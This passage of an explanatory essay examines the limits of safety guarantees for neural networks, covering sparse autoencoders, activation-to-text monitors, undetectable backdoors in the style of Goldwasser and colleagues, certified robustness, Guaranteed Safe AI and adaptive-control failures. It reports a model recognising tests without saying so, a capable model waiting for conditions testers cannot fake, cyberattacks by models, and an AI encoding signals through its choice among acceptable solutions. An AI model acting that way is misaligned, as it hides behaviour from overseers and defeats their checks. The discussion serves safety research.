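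Another assumption is that features are sparse, so only a few of a very large number are active at once. If this held exactly and researchers had the full list of features, they could rule out any behaviour whose features were absent. The standard tool for finding features is a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites each internal state as a combination of a few directions from a large dictionary.

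Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that inserting a leading sparse autoencoder at a single layer usually makes a language model predict text only as well as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computation. The autoencoder therefore leaves out much of what separates a strong model from a weak one, and it could leave out a harmful mechanism as well.

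In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argues that the dictionaries were a mistake. Researchers adopted them because single neurons seemed to mix unrelated concepts. Cammarata blames that appearance mostly on flaws in an early image model and on weak tools. With ordinary improvements to the architecture, 99–100% of the neurons in that model's last layer are easy to interpret, and Cammarata thinks the same is true of most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters.

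This would help greatly with understanding models, but less with guarantees. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) summarises a related Goodfire result: removing the weakest 92% of neuron activations in a language model raises its average prediction error by only 2.9%. That average could reflect no change on 999 texts out of 1,000 and a thirtyfold increase on the last. As testingthewaters recalls, one of the field's original aims was to anticipate problems before they appear in use, and those problems may well occur on texts like the last one.

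The third assumption is modularity, meaning that a network consists of circuits that do separate jobs and barely interact. If the separation were exact, it would solve much of the verification problem. A network of 300 ReLU units has 2³⁰⁰ on/off patterns, but if the units formed 30 separate blocks of 10, there would be only 30 × 2¹⁰, or about 31,000, patterns to check. Adding the blocks' output ranges would then give a valid bound on the network's output.

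In practice the separation between parts is approximate. In ARC's network with 432 weights, the five units that ARC understood are only weakly connected to most of the others, but a proof still has to account for those connections. Gross and colleagues' networks were essentially as accurate without the parts of the attention mechanism that depend on position, but the proofs still had to bound those parts. Winer adds that deception would arise from how parts interact, so checking that each part is harmless would not be enough unless the parts also could not coordinate.

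### Monitors that turn activity into text

The largest interpretability teams have moved away from seeking full explanations. In December 2025, Smith and colleagues announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that Google DeepMind's team had shifted from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems where it could measure progress. Anthropic's team followed a year later. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team had mainly aimed to understand the mechanisms of networks fully, by breaking networks into components and describing how these interact. This has proved difficult, and the team now favours work likely to improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

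Developers need to look inside models now because models increasingly solve problems without writing out their reasoning. Anthropic has also had to investigate incidents, including cyberattacks by its models on real systems, and such investigations often depend on what the model was "thinking" when it acted.

Tools that turn internal activity into text have made faster progress. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two copies of a language model. One copy receives a list of numbers representing an internal state of the original model and describes it in words. The other tries to reconstruct the numbers from the description alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions revealed cases in which the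 model internally represented its situation as a test but did not mention this in its output. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues confirmed their findings with other methods.

They had good reason to check, because the training does not directly reward descriptions for being true or even readable, only for letting the second copy recover the numbers. The same gap appeared with written reasoning, which has to pass on information but can do so in words that don't mean what they seem to. Accurate reconstruction is therefore evidence that a description contains the right information, but it does not prove that a human reader will understand it correctly.

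Anthropic already bases some of its production monitors on tools of this kind, but Lindsey does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

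## The sceptical case: hidden behaviour and guarantees of the wrong property

Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher, argues that deep networks are more like traffic, ecosystems and financial markets than like bridges. He calls such systems complex adaptive systems because their many interacting parts adapt to their surroundings and to one another. For example, when a city builds highways to relieve congestion, the extra capacity can attract so many drivers that congestion gets worse. Steinhardt thinks the usual engineering approaches of reliability, modularity and redundancy either miss the problem or are impossible to apply. Parts that a designer meant to keep separate come to depend on each other. Redundancy makes the system harder to change, because when someone alters one part, another takes over its work.

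The city expected more road to reduce congestion, but the drivers' response reversed the effect. In control theory terms, the city had the sign of the gain wrong. A planner who knew about the reversal could allow for it, but Steinhardt argues that such responses are hard to foresee.

Steinhardt's argument has less force against a proof about a finished network. If someone proves that every input in a set A produces an output in a set B, the proof holds however training arrived at the weights, and a network with fixed weights cannot adapt to it. Steinhardt grants that neurons, unlike drivers or firms, are not adaptive agents. But people adapt to a model even when the model stays the same. The attackers in the malware contest made changes that the monotone detector's theorem did not cover. Retraining also changes the network and can destroy a structure that someone had verified. If an unenforced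 structure survived many rounds of retraining on new data, that would be good evidence against Steinhardt's view.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

A network can also behave badly because someone designed it to. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a bank that pays an outside company to train a loan classifier. The network does well on the bank's test data, but the company keeps a secret key that lets it alter any application very slightly, perhaps in the last digits of the amount requested, so that the network approves it. The company can then sell this service to applicants. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient test can reveal such a backdoor. An efficient test is one whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the network's size.

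The idea comes from digital signatures, which anyone can check using public information but only the holder of a secret key can produce. A network can likewise react to inputs that only the key holder knows how to make.

Suppose one input in 2¹²⁸ activates the hidden behaviour. A tester who had tried a billion random inputs every second since the beginning of the universe would have about one chance in a trillion of having found one. A cleverer search might still succeed, so the proof also needs the cryptographic assumption, which rules out every efficient way of finding such inputs.

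The theorem's scope depends on what the inspector is allowed to see. A black-box inspector can submit inputs and read outputs but cannot look at the weights. Against this inspector, a dishonest trainer can put an undetectable backdoor in any model, whatever the training method. The proof assumes only that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute and hard to reverse. Even an inspector with the full code could not efficiently find a single input on which the altered network differs from the original. The code might still reveal a suspicious mechanism, which Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to hide.

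A white-box inspector sees everything, including the architecture, the weights, the training data and the random numbers used in training. The theorem for this case is much narrower, covering only networks with a single hidden layer of random weights, where training adjusts just the output layer. The company follows the agreed procedure on the agreed data but draws the random numbers from a tampered distribution. No efficient method can tell this distribution from the genuine one if certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are as hard as cryptographers believe. A version for ReLU networks depends on the difficulty of finding a faint pattern in random data.

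The white-box backdoor is weaker than the black-box one in that anyone who sees one application before and after the change can work out how to alter all the others.

### What this means for robustness certificates

Goldwasser and colleagues call their result "a significant theoretical roadblock to certifying adversarial robustness". A perfect training method would produce only networks that stay correct under small changes to the input. If such a method allows an undetectable backdoor, a dishonest trainer can deliver a network that no efficient test can distinguish from these robust ones, even though every input has a nearby version that makes the network give a wrong output.

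The certificate theorem for Lipschitz networks limits how far this reasoning goes. If a training method produces networks that have a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 by design and typically certify a radius of 0.5, a backdoor that works through changes shorter than 0.5 cannot coexist with those certificates. The bank can efficiently tell honest networks from backdoored ones by computing the layer norms and the margins on a few test inputs, and rejecting the network if the radii are too small. A white-box undetectable backdoor with changes that short is therefore impossible for this training method.

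This is consistent with both theorems. The black-box theorem applies to Lipschitz training too, but its inspector cannot read the weights, so it cannot compute the norms. The white-box theorem concerns networks with random hidden weights, which can be extremely sensitive to changes in their input. In the version with cosine units, the slope of one hidden unit can reach about 2π√d for an input of d numbers, or roughly 350 for a CIFAR-10 image. Any efficient certifier that never makes a false claim must assign tiny radii to nearly all honestly trained networks of this kind, because it cannot tell them from the backdoored ones.

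The theorem is therefore a strong argument for imposing structure. Finding a backdoor in an arbitrary network may be impossible, but requiring the network to come from a class with large certified radii reduces the inspection to a short calculation. Guarantees about average behaviour, such as compact proofs, don't offer this protection, because a backdoor need only change the network's behaviour on a tiny share of inputs.

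### Defence without detection

Further training can fail to remove a backdoor that a client cannot find. Goldwasser and colleagues show that a trainer can rewrite any network so that it computes the same function but gradient descent never changes its weights, whatever the loss. The rewrite adds one layer and a proportionate increase in size. However, they have not shown that their white-box backdoors can survive further training.

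The bank could also supply the random numbers and demand a cryptographic proof that the company ran the agreed procedure. This helps if the company provides only computing power, but it is much harder to arrange if the bank is also paying for expertise, because then the company chooses the procedure.

Another defence averages the network's output over nearby inputs. Let h be the delivered network, with a single number as its input and an output between −1 and 1. The bank replaces h with

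g(x) = (1/2σ) × (the integral of h from x − σ to x + σ).

Shifting x by δ drops a stretch of length δ from one end of the interval and adds one of the same length at the other. The values of h on the two stretches differ by at most 2, so

|g(x + δ) − g(x)| ≤ 2δ/(2σ) = δ/σ.

With σ = 0.5, a backdoor that shifts the input by 0.01 can move the output by at most 0.02, no matter how maliciously the company designed h. Randomized smoothing does the same with Gaussian noise in many dimensions.

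Averaging could also ruin the network's accuracy. Suppose h matches the true function f almost everywhere. Then g(x) is close to the average of f around x, which differs from f(x) by at most Kσ/2 if f has Lipschitz constant K. With K = 0.2 and σ = 0.5, that difference is at most 0.05. But if f jumps between −1 and 1 every 0.1, its average is close to zero everywhere, so g is useless.

Goldwasser and colleagues therefore assume that the true function and the distribution of inputs are smooth. This is a structural assumption about the task, so a dishonest trainer cannot violate it. The client can also check the averaged network's accuracy directly. The defence fails if an attacker can make changes much larger than σ without anyone noticing, and a trainer who knows σ can design the backdoor to use changes of that size.

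Paul Christiano and colleagues asked in 2024 which classes of functions can be defended. In their game, an attacker starts with a function from a known class and receives a randomly chosen input, the trigger. The attacker must find another function in the class that gives a different output on the trigger but the same output on almost every other input. A defender sees this second function and one input, and must decide whether that input is the trigger.

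A threshold function on the interval from 0 to 1 answers "no" below some threshold and "yes" above it. If the threshold is 0.5 and the trigger is 0.8, the attacker has to move the threshold past 0.8, which changes the answer on 30% of inputs. In this class of functions, a backdoor is possible only very close to the threshold.

Christiano and colleagues proved that an efficient defence exists for every class of functions that an efficient algorithm can learn from examples. The defender labels random inputs with the suspect function, learns a clean copy from them, and checks whether the copy agrees with the original on the input in question. The random inputs almost certainly miss the trigger, so the copy does not learn the backdoor. They also proved that no efficient defence exists for the class of all circuits of reasonable size, assuming that a strong form of program scrambling is possible.

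A large network's architecture alone defines a class much like the second one, so defenders again need a narrower structural assumption. The result shows that restricting the attacker to a random trigger makes defence possible for some useful classes. It does not refute Goldwasser and colleagues, whose dishonest company can choose its own triggers.

### Whether ordinary training would hide anything this well

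Both sets of theorems concern someone who deliberately hides something, and ordinary training involves no such person. Gradient descent strengthens behaviour that lowers the loss on training examples. A behaviour that only a secret key can activate would never affect the loss, so training would not select for it.

Goldwasser and colleagues describe their white-box result as a proof of concept. Engineers normally train all the layers of a network, and it remains open whether a backdoor planted in the initial random weights could survive that training.

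If an ordinary model hid a behaviour, the trigger would more likely be something the model could recognise for itself, such as signs that nobody was testing it. Testers can try to imitate such signs, or search the model's internal states for whatever responds to them, and no cryptographic theorem implies that these methods must fail. They might still fail in practice, because a capable model could wait for evidence that testers do not know how to fake.

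The theorems are a good reason not to trust a dishonest supplier's model just because it passes tests, but they are only weak evidence about accidental failures. A white-box undetectable backdoor that survived the ordinary training of a transformer would make the threat much more relevant to language models. The objection would be much weaker if someone proved that an efficient defence exists for a class that includes capable models, even when attackers can choose their triggers.

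### Certified and wrong

A certificate establishes only that a prediction is stable, so even a model with no hidden behaviour can have a valid certificate for a wrong answer. Brau and colleagues note that certifying correctness would require access to the true answer when the model runs, and that no current method is close to achieving this.

Stability can itself cause errors. Suppose two images that show different things are a distance D apart. If a classifier's label is certified to stay the same within a radius of D or more around one image, the classifier must give both images the same label, so the certificate proves that it mislabels at least one of them.

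A handwritten 3 on a grid of 28 by 28 pixels, with 0 for black and 1 for white, could become an 8 if nine black pixels turned white and closed its gaps. That change has Euclidean length √9 = 3, so a model with a certified radius of more than 3 at the original image must classify the 8 as a 3. Changing all 784 pixels by about 0.107 also has length 3, but would usually leave the digit readable. Because the two changes have the same length, no Euclidean radius can exclude the first and allow the second.

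Other distance measures have similar limits. If the certificate allows each pixel to change by up to 0.5, every image can be changed to the same uniform grey. A model certified at this radius for all images would have to give them all the same label.

In 2020, Florian Tramèr and colleagues made small changes to images that altered the correct answer, according to human judges, but certified models provably kept their original predictions. They called this fault excessive invariance and found that defences against the usual attacks made it worse.

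Certified robust accuracy does not detect this. Researchers check the model's label only at the original image and assume that it is correct throughout the certified region. That assumption is safe for a radius as small as 36/255 but becomes doubtful as the radius grows, and researchers have tried hard to increase the radius. They could check the assumption for any given radius by searching for the most misleading images inside it and asking people to label them.

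A different problem arises when an attacker makes a change larger than the certified radius. The lender in the earlier example approves applicants who score above zero, and the certified radius is the score's distance from zero. An applicant whose true score is −0.3 falsifies enough of the form to reach 0.6. The lender approves the application and can certify the decision within a radius of 0.6, twice the radius for the honest form. The certificate is valid because small changes to the submitted form would not alter the decision, but the applicant committed the fraud before the lender received the form.

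Amin Ghiasi and colleagues carried out an attack of this kind on certified image classifiers in 2020. They made changes that were mathematically large but hard to see, which moved the images well inside the region the classifiers assigned to the wrong class. The classifiers mislabelled the images and issued certificates for the wrong labels.

Such changes are easy to find because distance adds up over many pixels. Brightening every value in a 224-by-224 colour image by five levels out of 255 moves it a distance of about 7.6, well beyond the radii of 36/255 and 1 for which Hu and colleagues trained their ImageNet networks. A large certified radius is therefore not a sign that an input is genuine.

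Neither attack shows a mistake in the certificate theorem. The theorem guarantees that the prediction stays the same within a given distance, but this is only a stand-in for what people want, which is a model that responds to changes that matter and ignores the rest. Nobody has expressed that requirement as a formula for photographs.

### Guaranteed Safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, by David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and fifteen co-authors, starts from the property people want. It defines a guarantee relative to a specification and a model of the world. The world model describes mathematically what would happen after each possible output of the AI, and the specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier checks the AI or its output against both and produces a proof or a bound on the probability of harm. Without a world model, a proof could cover only the AI's outputs and not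 their effects, which most people care about.

A guarantee can rest on structural assumptions about the world instead of the network. The final layer that corrected a controller's actions in the work of Donti and colleagues is a small example. It combined assumed bounds on a physical plant with the requirement that a Lyapunov function decrease, and it worked whatever the neural network proposed. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* likewise makes no assumption about how developers built the AI, which can remain completely uninterpretable.

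The paper ranks ways of building each component by how much safety they would provide. World models range from a trained black-box simulator, through causal models that human experts have fully audited, to models proved consistent with the laws of physics. Specifications range from the intuitions of human judges, through hand-written rules for limited properties, to a complete account of what people want.

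Human behaviour is particularly hard to model, because an accurate and readable model of it would amount to a general AI. The paper therefore suggests that the world model give only a set of things people might do, and that the verifier check that the specification holds for all of them.

Writing specifications is routine for controllers but harder for chatbots. A rule against giving harmful advice requires a detailed world model, because the harm may depend on facts outside the conversation. A rule against giving advice the AI believes to be harmful instead requires a reliable way to read beliefs from the network. Ramnauth and colleagues add that the same reply may support one person and hurt another, and that a conversation can gradually become harmful even if no single reply breaks a rule.

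An error in the world model also weakens the guarantee. According to the paper, if the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a proof about n steps holds in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε = 0.0001, this lower bound is about 99% for 100 steps and 37% for 10,000.

### Dickson's objections and the replies

In one of the most detailed critiques of the programme, Andrew Dickson mainly argues that proofs apply to symbols and not to the world. For example, engineers used formal methods to check the software of the lander that put the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. They proved that the program would run as designed, but they proved nothing about the landing itself or what would happen if a transistor failed.

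Dickson argues that the most serious threats from AI, such as engineered viruses and misinformation, involve human bodies and minds, which nobody can model precisely. He cites a 2022 simulation that covered 20 minutes in the life of one deliberately minimal cell. Nobody can collect the data about starting conditions that even a perfect model would need. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, calls the biology needed for proofs about such threats "wildly past the state of the art".

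Nora Ammann, a co-author of the original paper, answers these points in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, mainly by arguing that a world model can be true without being precise. A model that only bounds a temperature below 50 degrees is enough to prove that a material with a melting point of 60 degrees will not melt, and it does not need the exact starting temperature. Formal-methods researchers call such a model a sound overapproximation because it allows for everything that can really happen, and possibly more. Engineers can add a monitor that switches to a simpler backup controller if the world departs from the model.

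Dickson also says that supporters of the approach promise a failure rate of zero. Martinez Suñe replies that the specification may set an acceptable probability of harm. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* supports this reply, since its definition allows probabilistic bounds.

Ammann applies the idea of overapproximation to viruses. To show that a virus cannot infect people, it would be enough to prove that no pairing of a protein the virus codes for with a protein on the surface of human cells lets the virus in. This requires modelling only small patches of membrane, not a whole body. The test would reject some harmless sequences, including useful gene therapies, but would never pass an infectious one.

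This is a good answer to the claim that only a full simulation could work, though Ammann concedes that the wider plan is beyond current capabilities. The approach also narrows the property being guaranteed, so a sequence could pass the test and still harm people in another way, such as by coding for a poison.

Overapproximation is much less promising for human minds. One commenter on Ammann's post asks how anyone would construct a sound overapproximation of human psychology. A world model that allows a reader to respond to a message in any way is sound, but it includes a harmful response to every message, so the verifier will reject everything the AI writes. Limiting the model to realistic responses requires the psychological knowledge that is missing. Another commenter calls the claim that useful overapproximations are feasible "risible". That seems too sweeping, since engineers already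 use such bounds for aircraft and drones.

Ammann accepts that the approach is poorly suited to chatbots and proposes it for domains that scientists understand well, such as power grids and supply chains. This means giving up on proving that a general-purpose assistant is harmless, but it leaves open whether verified applications could protect society from a dangerous AI.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* gives a more general reply to the objection that the world is too complex. The AI systems that people fear most could carry out complicated plans reliably, which would require accurate predictions of the world. On this argument, if such predictions are possible, a safety proof should be able to use them too. This shows at most that a good world model could exist. A trustworthy proof needs a model that people can audit, and the AI's own model may be as hard to read as the rest of the system.

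A very capable AI might also hide something harmful in a plan that passes every check. Ammann proposes requiring a proof that the AI's solution is the only acceptable one. The AI can then only give that solution or decline, which leaves it one bit of influence. If 1,024 solutions were acceptable, its choice among them could carry ten bits, enough to encode a short signal. Few practical tasks have a unique solution, so it is more realistic to cap the number of bits.

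Dickson expects AI to help find proofs, but thinks it will be too late by the time AI can help write the models and specifications. Ammann expects AI assistants to help experts write both models and specifications, partly by generating counterexamples that reveal gaps. Researchers could test this disagreement by publishing a world model of a physical system with people in it in advance, and proving a limit on the rate of harm that is low enough to be useful. If the observed rate stayed within the limit over years of operation, Dickson's central objection would fail for that kind of system.

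### The Safeguarded AI programme

The largest attempt to build such systems is a £59 million programme run by the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funding body. When it began in 2024 under Dalrymple, it aimed to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical industries under mathematical guarantees, and to build agreement that developers should deploy powerful AI only behind a verifying "gatekeeper".

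ARIA has since abandoned much of that plan. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple writes that the agency cancelled its search for a team to develop specialised AI for the programme because frontier models had improved faster than he expected. He thought they would soon have many of the necessary abilities anyway. ARIA redirected the £18 million set aside for that work to software tools for modelling and proof.

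ARIA also dropped a planned second round of industrial applications. According to its *Safeguarded AI* page, those projects were meant to demonstrate a safer way to deploy AI than an open chat interface, based on the hypothesis that developers might not make high-risk models openly available. ARIA now considers that hypothesis false.

Ammann has taken over as director, and Dalrymple has become an adviser. In *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), Ammann sets out the new thesis that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper has become less likely. The programme, which is due to end in late 2027, now aims to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. ARIA's *Funded projects* page lists several of the original theory projects as closed and others as active, with funding open for teams that build and verify security-critical components.

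These changes have moved the work towards software, where Dickson always accepted that proofs are useful. They do not show that he was right about world models, since ARIA's stated reasons are the pace of AI progress and the lack of international agreement, and the programme still funds work on modelling physical systems. Hatfield-Dodds also favours verified software, but denies that it can replace other work on AI safety.

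Ammann also comes close to Dickson in the new thesis, writing that as AI takes over the search for proofs, trust will rest increasingly on the specifications and assumptions, which people must audit carefully. Dickson had asked how someone who receives a proof can know that it describes the system in front of them, and the thesis treats this problem as unsolved. Ammann had earlier suggested cryptographic authentication and tamper-resistant hardware.

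Cybersecurity will at least provide a clear test. Besides paying teams to build verified components, ARIA invited others to attack them. An attacker who breaks a component without finding an error in its proof will have found something missing from the specification or the hardware model.

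## What happens when the assumed structure is slightly false

A real system almost never belongs exactly to the class that a theorem describes. A small mismatch might weaken the guarantee slightly or make it fail completely. Control theorists faced this problem in the early 1980s, as researchers who certify neural networks do now.

### Rohrs's counterexample

By the end of the 1970s, several groups had proved that their adaptive controllers were stable for every plant in an assumed class. Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1982), in *Robustness of Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, examined what such controllers do when the plant lies outside the class. In their best-known example, the designer assumes that the plant is 2/(s + 1), which is shorthand for y' = −y + 2u. The simulated plant also contains the factor

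229/(s² + 30s + 229).

This factor describes a fast, heavily damped response that dies away with a time constant of about 1/15 of a second. Slow signals pass through it almost unchanged, and one at 1 radian per second shrinks by less than half a per cent. But the factor raises the relative degree from 1, the value assumed in the stability proof, to 3.

The controller applies u = k_r r + k_y y, where r is the reference input (the output that the operator asks for), and it adjusts both gains as it runs. The simulations in Rohrs and colleagues' 1985 paper started from gains that make the true plant stable:

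| Reference input | Disturbance added to the output | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 + 1.85 sin 16.1t | none | unstable |
| 0.3 + 2.0 sin 8t | none | no instability seen |
| 2.0 | 0.5 sin 16.1t | unstable |
| 2.0 | 0.5 sin 8t | unstable after a slow drift |
| 0 | 3.0 | unstable after a long delay |

The frequency 16.1 comes from the unmodelled factor. With fixed feedback u = −Ky, the assumed plant is stable for every positive K. The characteristic polynomial of the true loop is

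s³ + 31s² + 259s + 229 + 458K,

and the loop is stable only if 31 × 259 exceeds 229 + 458K, so K must stay below about 17. At that limit the loop oscillates at √259, or 16.1 radians per second. The assumed part of the plant delays a signal of that frequency by 86 degrees and the unmodelled factor delays it by another 94. The total is 180 degrees, so the output moves in the opposite direction to the input.

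An adaptive controller can reach instability at this frequency even while its gains are well inside the stable range. Its adjustment rule multiplies the error by a measured signal, integrates the result, and multiplies by the signal again. If the signal is c sin ωt and the error is b sin ωt, their product averages bc/2, so the integral grows like bct/2. The rule's output then contains the term

½ b c² t sin ωt,

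which is the error magnified by ½c²t. This factor grows for as long as the oscillation lasts. A large correction is harmless if it opposes the error, but a delay of 180 degrees turns it into one that adds to the error. At 8 radians per second the total delay is only about 138 degrees, which fits the absence of instability in the second run.

The proof allowed such large gains because the passivity theorem requires a sign property but puts no limit on gain. A relative degree of 1 helped secure that property by keeping the phase lag within 90 degrees. The unmodelled factor destroys the property. The small-gain theorem cannot be used instead, because the adjustment rule has infinite gain, as Rohrs and colleagues proved.

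The fourth run failed differently. The output seemed to settle into a small, steady oscillation, but k_y kept drifting until the loop became unstable. Rohrs and colleagues report that, with a constant reference, a sinusoidal disturbance of any frequency caused such drift in every system they analysed.

### Drift in one dimension

The scalar controller with k' = x², whose stability proof worked for every a, shows how the drift arises. Add a constant disturbance d:

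x' = ax − kx + d,  k' = x².

Once k is well above a, the state stays close to the value that makes x' zero, which is d/(k − a). Substituting this into the second equation gives (k − a)²k' ≈ d², and integrating gives

k ≈ a + (3d²t)^(1/3).

The gain therefore grows without bound, roughly as the cube root of time, while the state still tends to zero, as in the example from Berger and colleagues.

Now suppose that the input reaches the plant through two lags of 0.01 seconds each, which the designer left out of the model. With a = 3 and a fixed gain k, the characteristic polynomial is

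(s − 3)(0.01s + 1)² + k = 0.0001s³ + 0.0197s² + 0.94s + k − 3.

Stability requires the gain k to satisfy k > 3 and 0.0197 × 0.94 > 0.0001(k − 3), so its upper limit is about 188. By the cube-root formula, the gain reaches that limit in about 24 days with a disturbance of 1, six hours with a disturbance of 10, and nearly seven years with a disturbance of 0.1. The time is proportional to 1/d², where d is the size of the disturbance, and Rohrs and colleagues found the same relationship in their system. The gain never decreases, because k' can't be negative.

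Neither modelling error is enough on its own here. Without the lags, k grows forever but x tends to zero. If there is no disturbance and x starts at 1, k settles near 6, where such short lags barely matter.

A very large starting value can also cause failure without a disturbance. From x = 1,000, k passes 188 in about 0.0002 seconds, before the lagged input has any real effect. This agrees with *Robust Redesign of Adaptive Control* (1984), which found that with fast unmodelled dynamics the guarantee no longer covers every starting state, but the plant still settles from a limited region.

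### What each repair needs to know

Rohrs and colleagues concluded in 1983 that existing adaptive algorithms "cannot be used with confidence in practical designs". Karl Johan Åström, a leading figure in adaptive control, offered another explanation in a commentary printed with the 1985 paper. A constant reference provides enough information to determine one parameter, but the controller was adjusting two. To hold the output of the example plant at r, the gains only have to satisfy

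k_r + k_y = 1/2.

Both (1.15, −0.65) and (20.5, −20) satisfy this equation, but the second pair makes the true plant unstable. A disturbance can push the gains along this line with little visible effect on the output until they cross the limit.

Åström's remedy was to use a reference signal that varies enough to determine both gains, at frequencies low enough for the model to be accurate. If the operator's commands do not vary enough, the controller can add small test signals or stop adapting. Åström summed this up as "don't fit a model to bad data". Rohrs and colleagues agreed that such variation can help, but warned that it has to outweigh the disturbances and may allow only extremely small modelling errors. To use the remedy, a designer must know the frequency range in which the model is reliable.

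The repair that Berger and colleagues used is a dead zone, which stops the adaptation while the error is below a tolerance λ. On the scalar plant with a constant disturbance, the gain k then stops growing at about a + d/λ. With a = 3 and d = 1, this limit is 13 for λ = 0.1 and 203 for λ = 0.005, but in the second case the lags make the plant unstable before k reaches the limit. If the plant has unmodelled lags, the designer therefore needs a bound on the disturbance and some idea of how much gain the lags allow.

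Leakage pulls the gain back towards zero:

k' = x² − σk.

With a = 3, d = 1 and σ = 0.01, k settles at about 6.8. The leak also acts when there is no disturbance, so x then settles at a magnitude of 0.17 instead of zero. A common variant avoids this error by turning the leak off while the parameters stay inside a known bound, but someone has to supply that bound. Matsutani, Annaswamy and colleagues (2011) note in *Trustable Autonomous Systems Using Adaptive Control* that proofs for leakage under bounded disturbances have long existed. Unmodelled dynamics are harder because they create a disturbance that grows with the plant's signals.

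Projection keeps the parameters inside a known set. Suppose the designer knows that a is at most 10 and never lets the gain k exceed 20. If a is 3, the loop remains stable with k at 20 and two lags of up to about 0.065 seconds each. If a is 10, the limit is about 0.038 seconds each. The gain cannot fall or exceed 20, so it settles, and the designer can say exactly how large a model error the controller tolerates. Projection requires a bound on a, which the original theorem did not need.

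Matsutani and colleagues proved a general result of this kind for linear plants whose states the controller can measure. All signals stay bounded from any starting state if the unmodelled dynamics satisfy a stated inequality, which they reduce to

4 β_m β_η θ_max λ_max < 1.

Here θ_max bounds the feedback gains and λ_max bounds the unknown strength of the input. β_m depends on the chosen reference model, and β_η is small when the unmodelled dynamics are weak and die away quickly. With β_m = 0.5 and λ_max = 2, β_η can be at most 0.025 if θ_max is 10, and at most 0.0125 if θ_max is 20. Greater uncertainty about the parameters therefore reduces how much error in the assumed structure a designer can tolerate.

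The derivation of the short inequality treats the eigenvectors of a matrix as eigenvectors of its transpose, which is false for many matrices. The theorem's original condition does not depend on that step. Matsutani and colleagues acknowledge that their corresponding condition for time delays essentially requires the plant to be stable without control.

### The X-15-3 crash

On 15 November 1967, the third X-15, a rocket-powered research aircraft, went out of control at 230,000 feet and nearly five times the speed of sound, and its pilot, Michael Adams, died. Textbook discussions of adaptive control often include the accident. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014) describes it as the only aerospace flight accident to have killed the crew of a vehicle with an adaptive flight control system.

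The adaptive controller was only part of the cause. *The X-15 3-65 Accident* (Orr, Statler and Barshi, 2014) traces the crash to failures in the electrical power, flight controls and instruments, which also affected the pilot's decisions. It also cites oversights in the design of the interface between pilot and machine. The order of events supports this account. Adams reported a spin at 10:34:01, and the aircraft came out of it 29 seconds later in an inverted dive. The adaptive system began to oscillate only after that, at 10:34:37, driving the control surfaces back and forth as fast as they could move.

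The crash shows how much a simple model of an aircraft can leave out, though it is not an example of a failed guarantee, because the controller had no stability proof. According to NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System*, engineers had already met structural resonance and limits on actuator speed while developing the system. Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, later reproduced the controller's behaviour in a detailed simulation and proposed a "provably correct" design. Their fuller account, *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15-3 Flight Revisited* (Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, 2010), describes a controller that allows for limits on how far the control surfaces can move. A proof for such a controller still covers only the limits and dynamics the designer modelled.

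### A false Lipschitz constant

The certificate for Lipschitz networks is much less sensitive to small errors in its premise. The certified radius is the margin M divided by √2 L, so a small percentage error in L produces an error of about the same percentage in the radius. If the margin is 0.7 and the true constant is 1, but the calculation uses 0.95, the reported radius is 0.521 instead of 0.495, about 5% too large. The guarantee still holds up to 0.495.

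But software can get L wrong by far more than 5%. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, found three exploitable faults in a certifier that Leino and colleagues published in 2021. One made it underestimate the Lipschitz constants of networks with small weights. Another made it certify any input for which all classes had equal scores, although such an input lies on a decision boundary. The third was a rounding error that could reduce a computed constant to zero.

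To demonstrate the first fault, Tobler and colleagues used an ordinary network trained on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, and rescaled its weights while leaving its true constants essentially unchanged. The certifier reported that 98.42% of the 10,000 test images were both correctly classified and robust at radius 1.58. But for 8,682 of the images it had certified, Tobler and colleagues found a change within that radius that altered the prediction. The certificate theorem was still correct, but it assumes that L is an upper bound, which was false here.

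The certifier also had a weakness that would have remained in bug-free code. It estimated the largest singular value of each weight matrix by power iteration, which starts with a vector v, repeatedly replaces it with WᵀWv, and measures how much W stretches the result. The stretch of one particular vector can never exceed the largest singular value, so the estimate is never too high. Take

W = [2, 0; 0, 1],

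whose largest singular value is 2. From v = (1, 1), successive estimates are 1.581, 1.955 and 1.997. From v = (0, 1), every estimate is 1.

The estimate usually becomes very accurate, but a proof needs a number that is guaranteed not to be below the largest singular value. Gram iteration approaches that value from above. It starts with the square root of the sum of the squared entries of W, which is never below the largest singular value. It then replaces W with WᵀW, repeats the calculation and takes the appropriate root. For the same matrix, the successive bounds are 2.236, 2.031 and 2.001.

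Tobler and colleagues built a certifier that uses Gram iteration and proved its code correct with a program verifier, assuming a few standard facts of linear algebra. On an MNIST network trained for robustness, the new certifier certified 95.74% of test images at radius 0.3, compared with 95.76% for the older one. On a CIFAR-10 network, the difference was 0.30 percentage points. The older certifier was therefore nearly right about networks that nobody had tampered with, but users could not tell from its output when it was badly wrong.

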